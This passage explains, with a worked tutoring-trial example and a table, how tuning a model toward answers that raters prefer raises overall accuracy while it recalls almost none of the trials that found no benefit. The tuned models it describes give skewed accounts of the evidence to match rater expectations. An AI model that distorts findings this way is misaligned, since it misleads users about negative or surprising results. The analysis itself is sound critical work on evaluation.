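Raters have good reason to prefer the expected answer, since expected results are usually correct. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training has reduced some errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A model that treated every surprising claim as true unless it was clearly false would probably be wrong more often.

The tutoring example can test this defence. Suppose 80 of 100 trials found the expected benefit and 20 found none. The starting model recalls 70% of each group correctly, and raters prefer the expected answer 60% of the time, whether it is right or wrong.

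| | Expected results recalled correctly | Surprising results recalled correctly | Accuracy over all 100 | Trials recalled as showing a benefit (true number: 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 70% | 70% | 70% | 62 |
| Tuned, β = 1 | 78% | 61% | 74% | 70 |
| Tuned, β = 0.5 | 84% | 51% | 77% | 77 |
| Tuned, β = 0.1 | 99% | 4% | 80% | 99 |

The defence holds for overall accuracy, which rises as the pull toward the expected answer gets stronger. A moderate pull also makes the model's count of successful trials more accurate, because the untuned model recalls many successes as failures. With the strongest pull, the model is most accurate about individual trials, but it recalls almost all of them as supporting tutoring, when a fifth found no benefit.

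Any of the four versions would correctly answer whether tutoring usually works, but the model before tuning would be better for questions about one of the 20 unsuccessful trials or about why tutoring sometimes fails. Developers who compared the versions by overall accuracy alone would choose the one that recalls almost none of those trials correctly.
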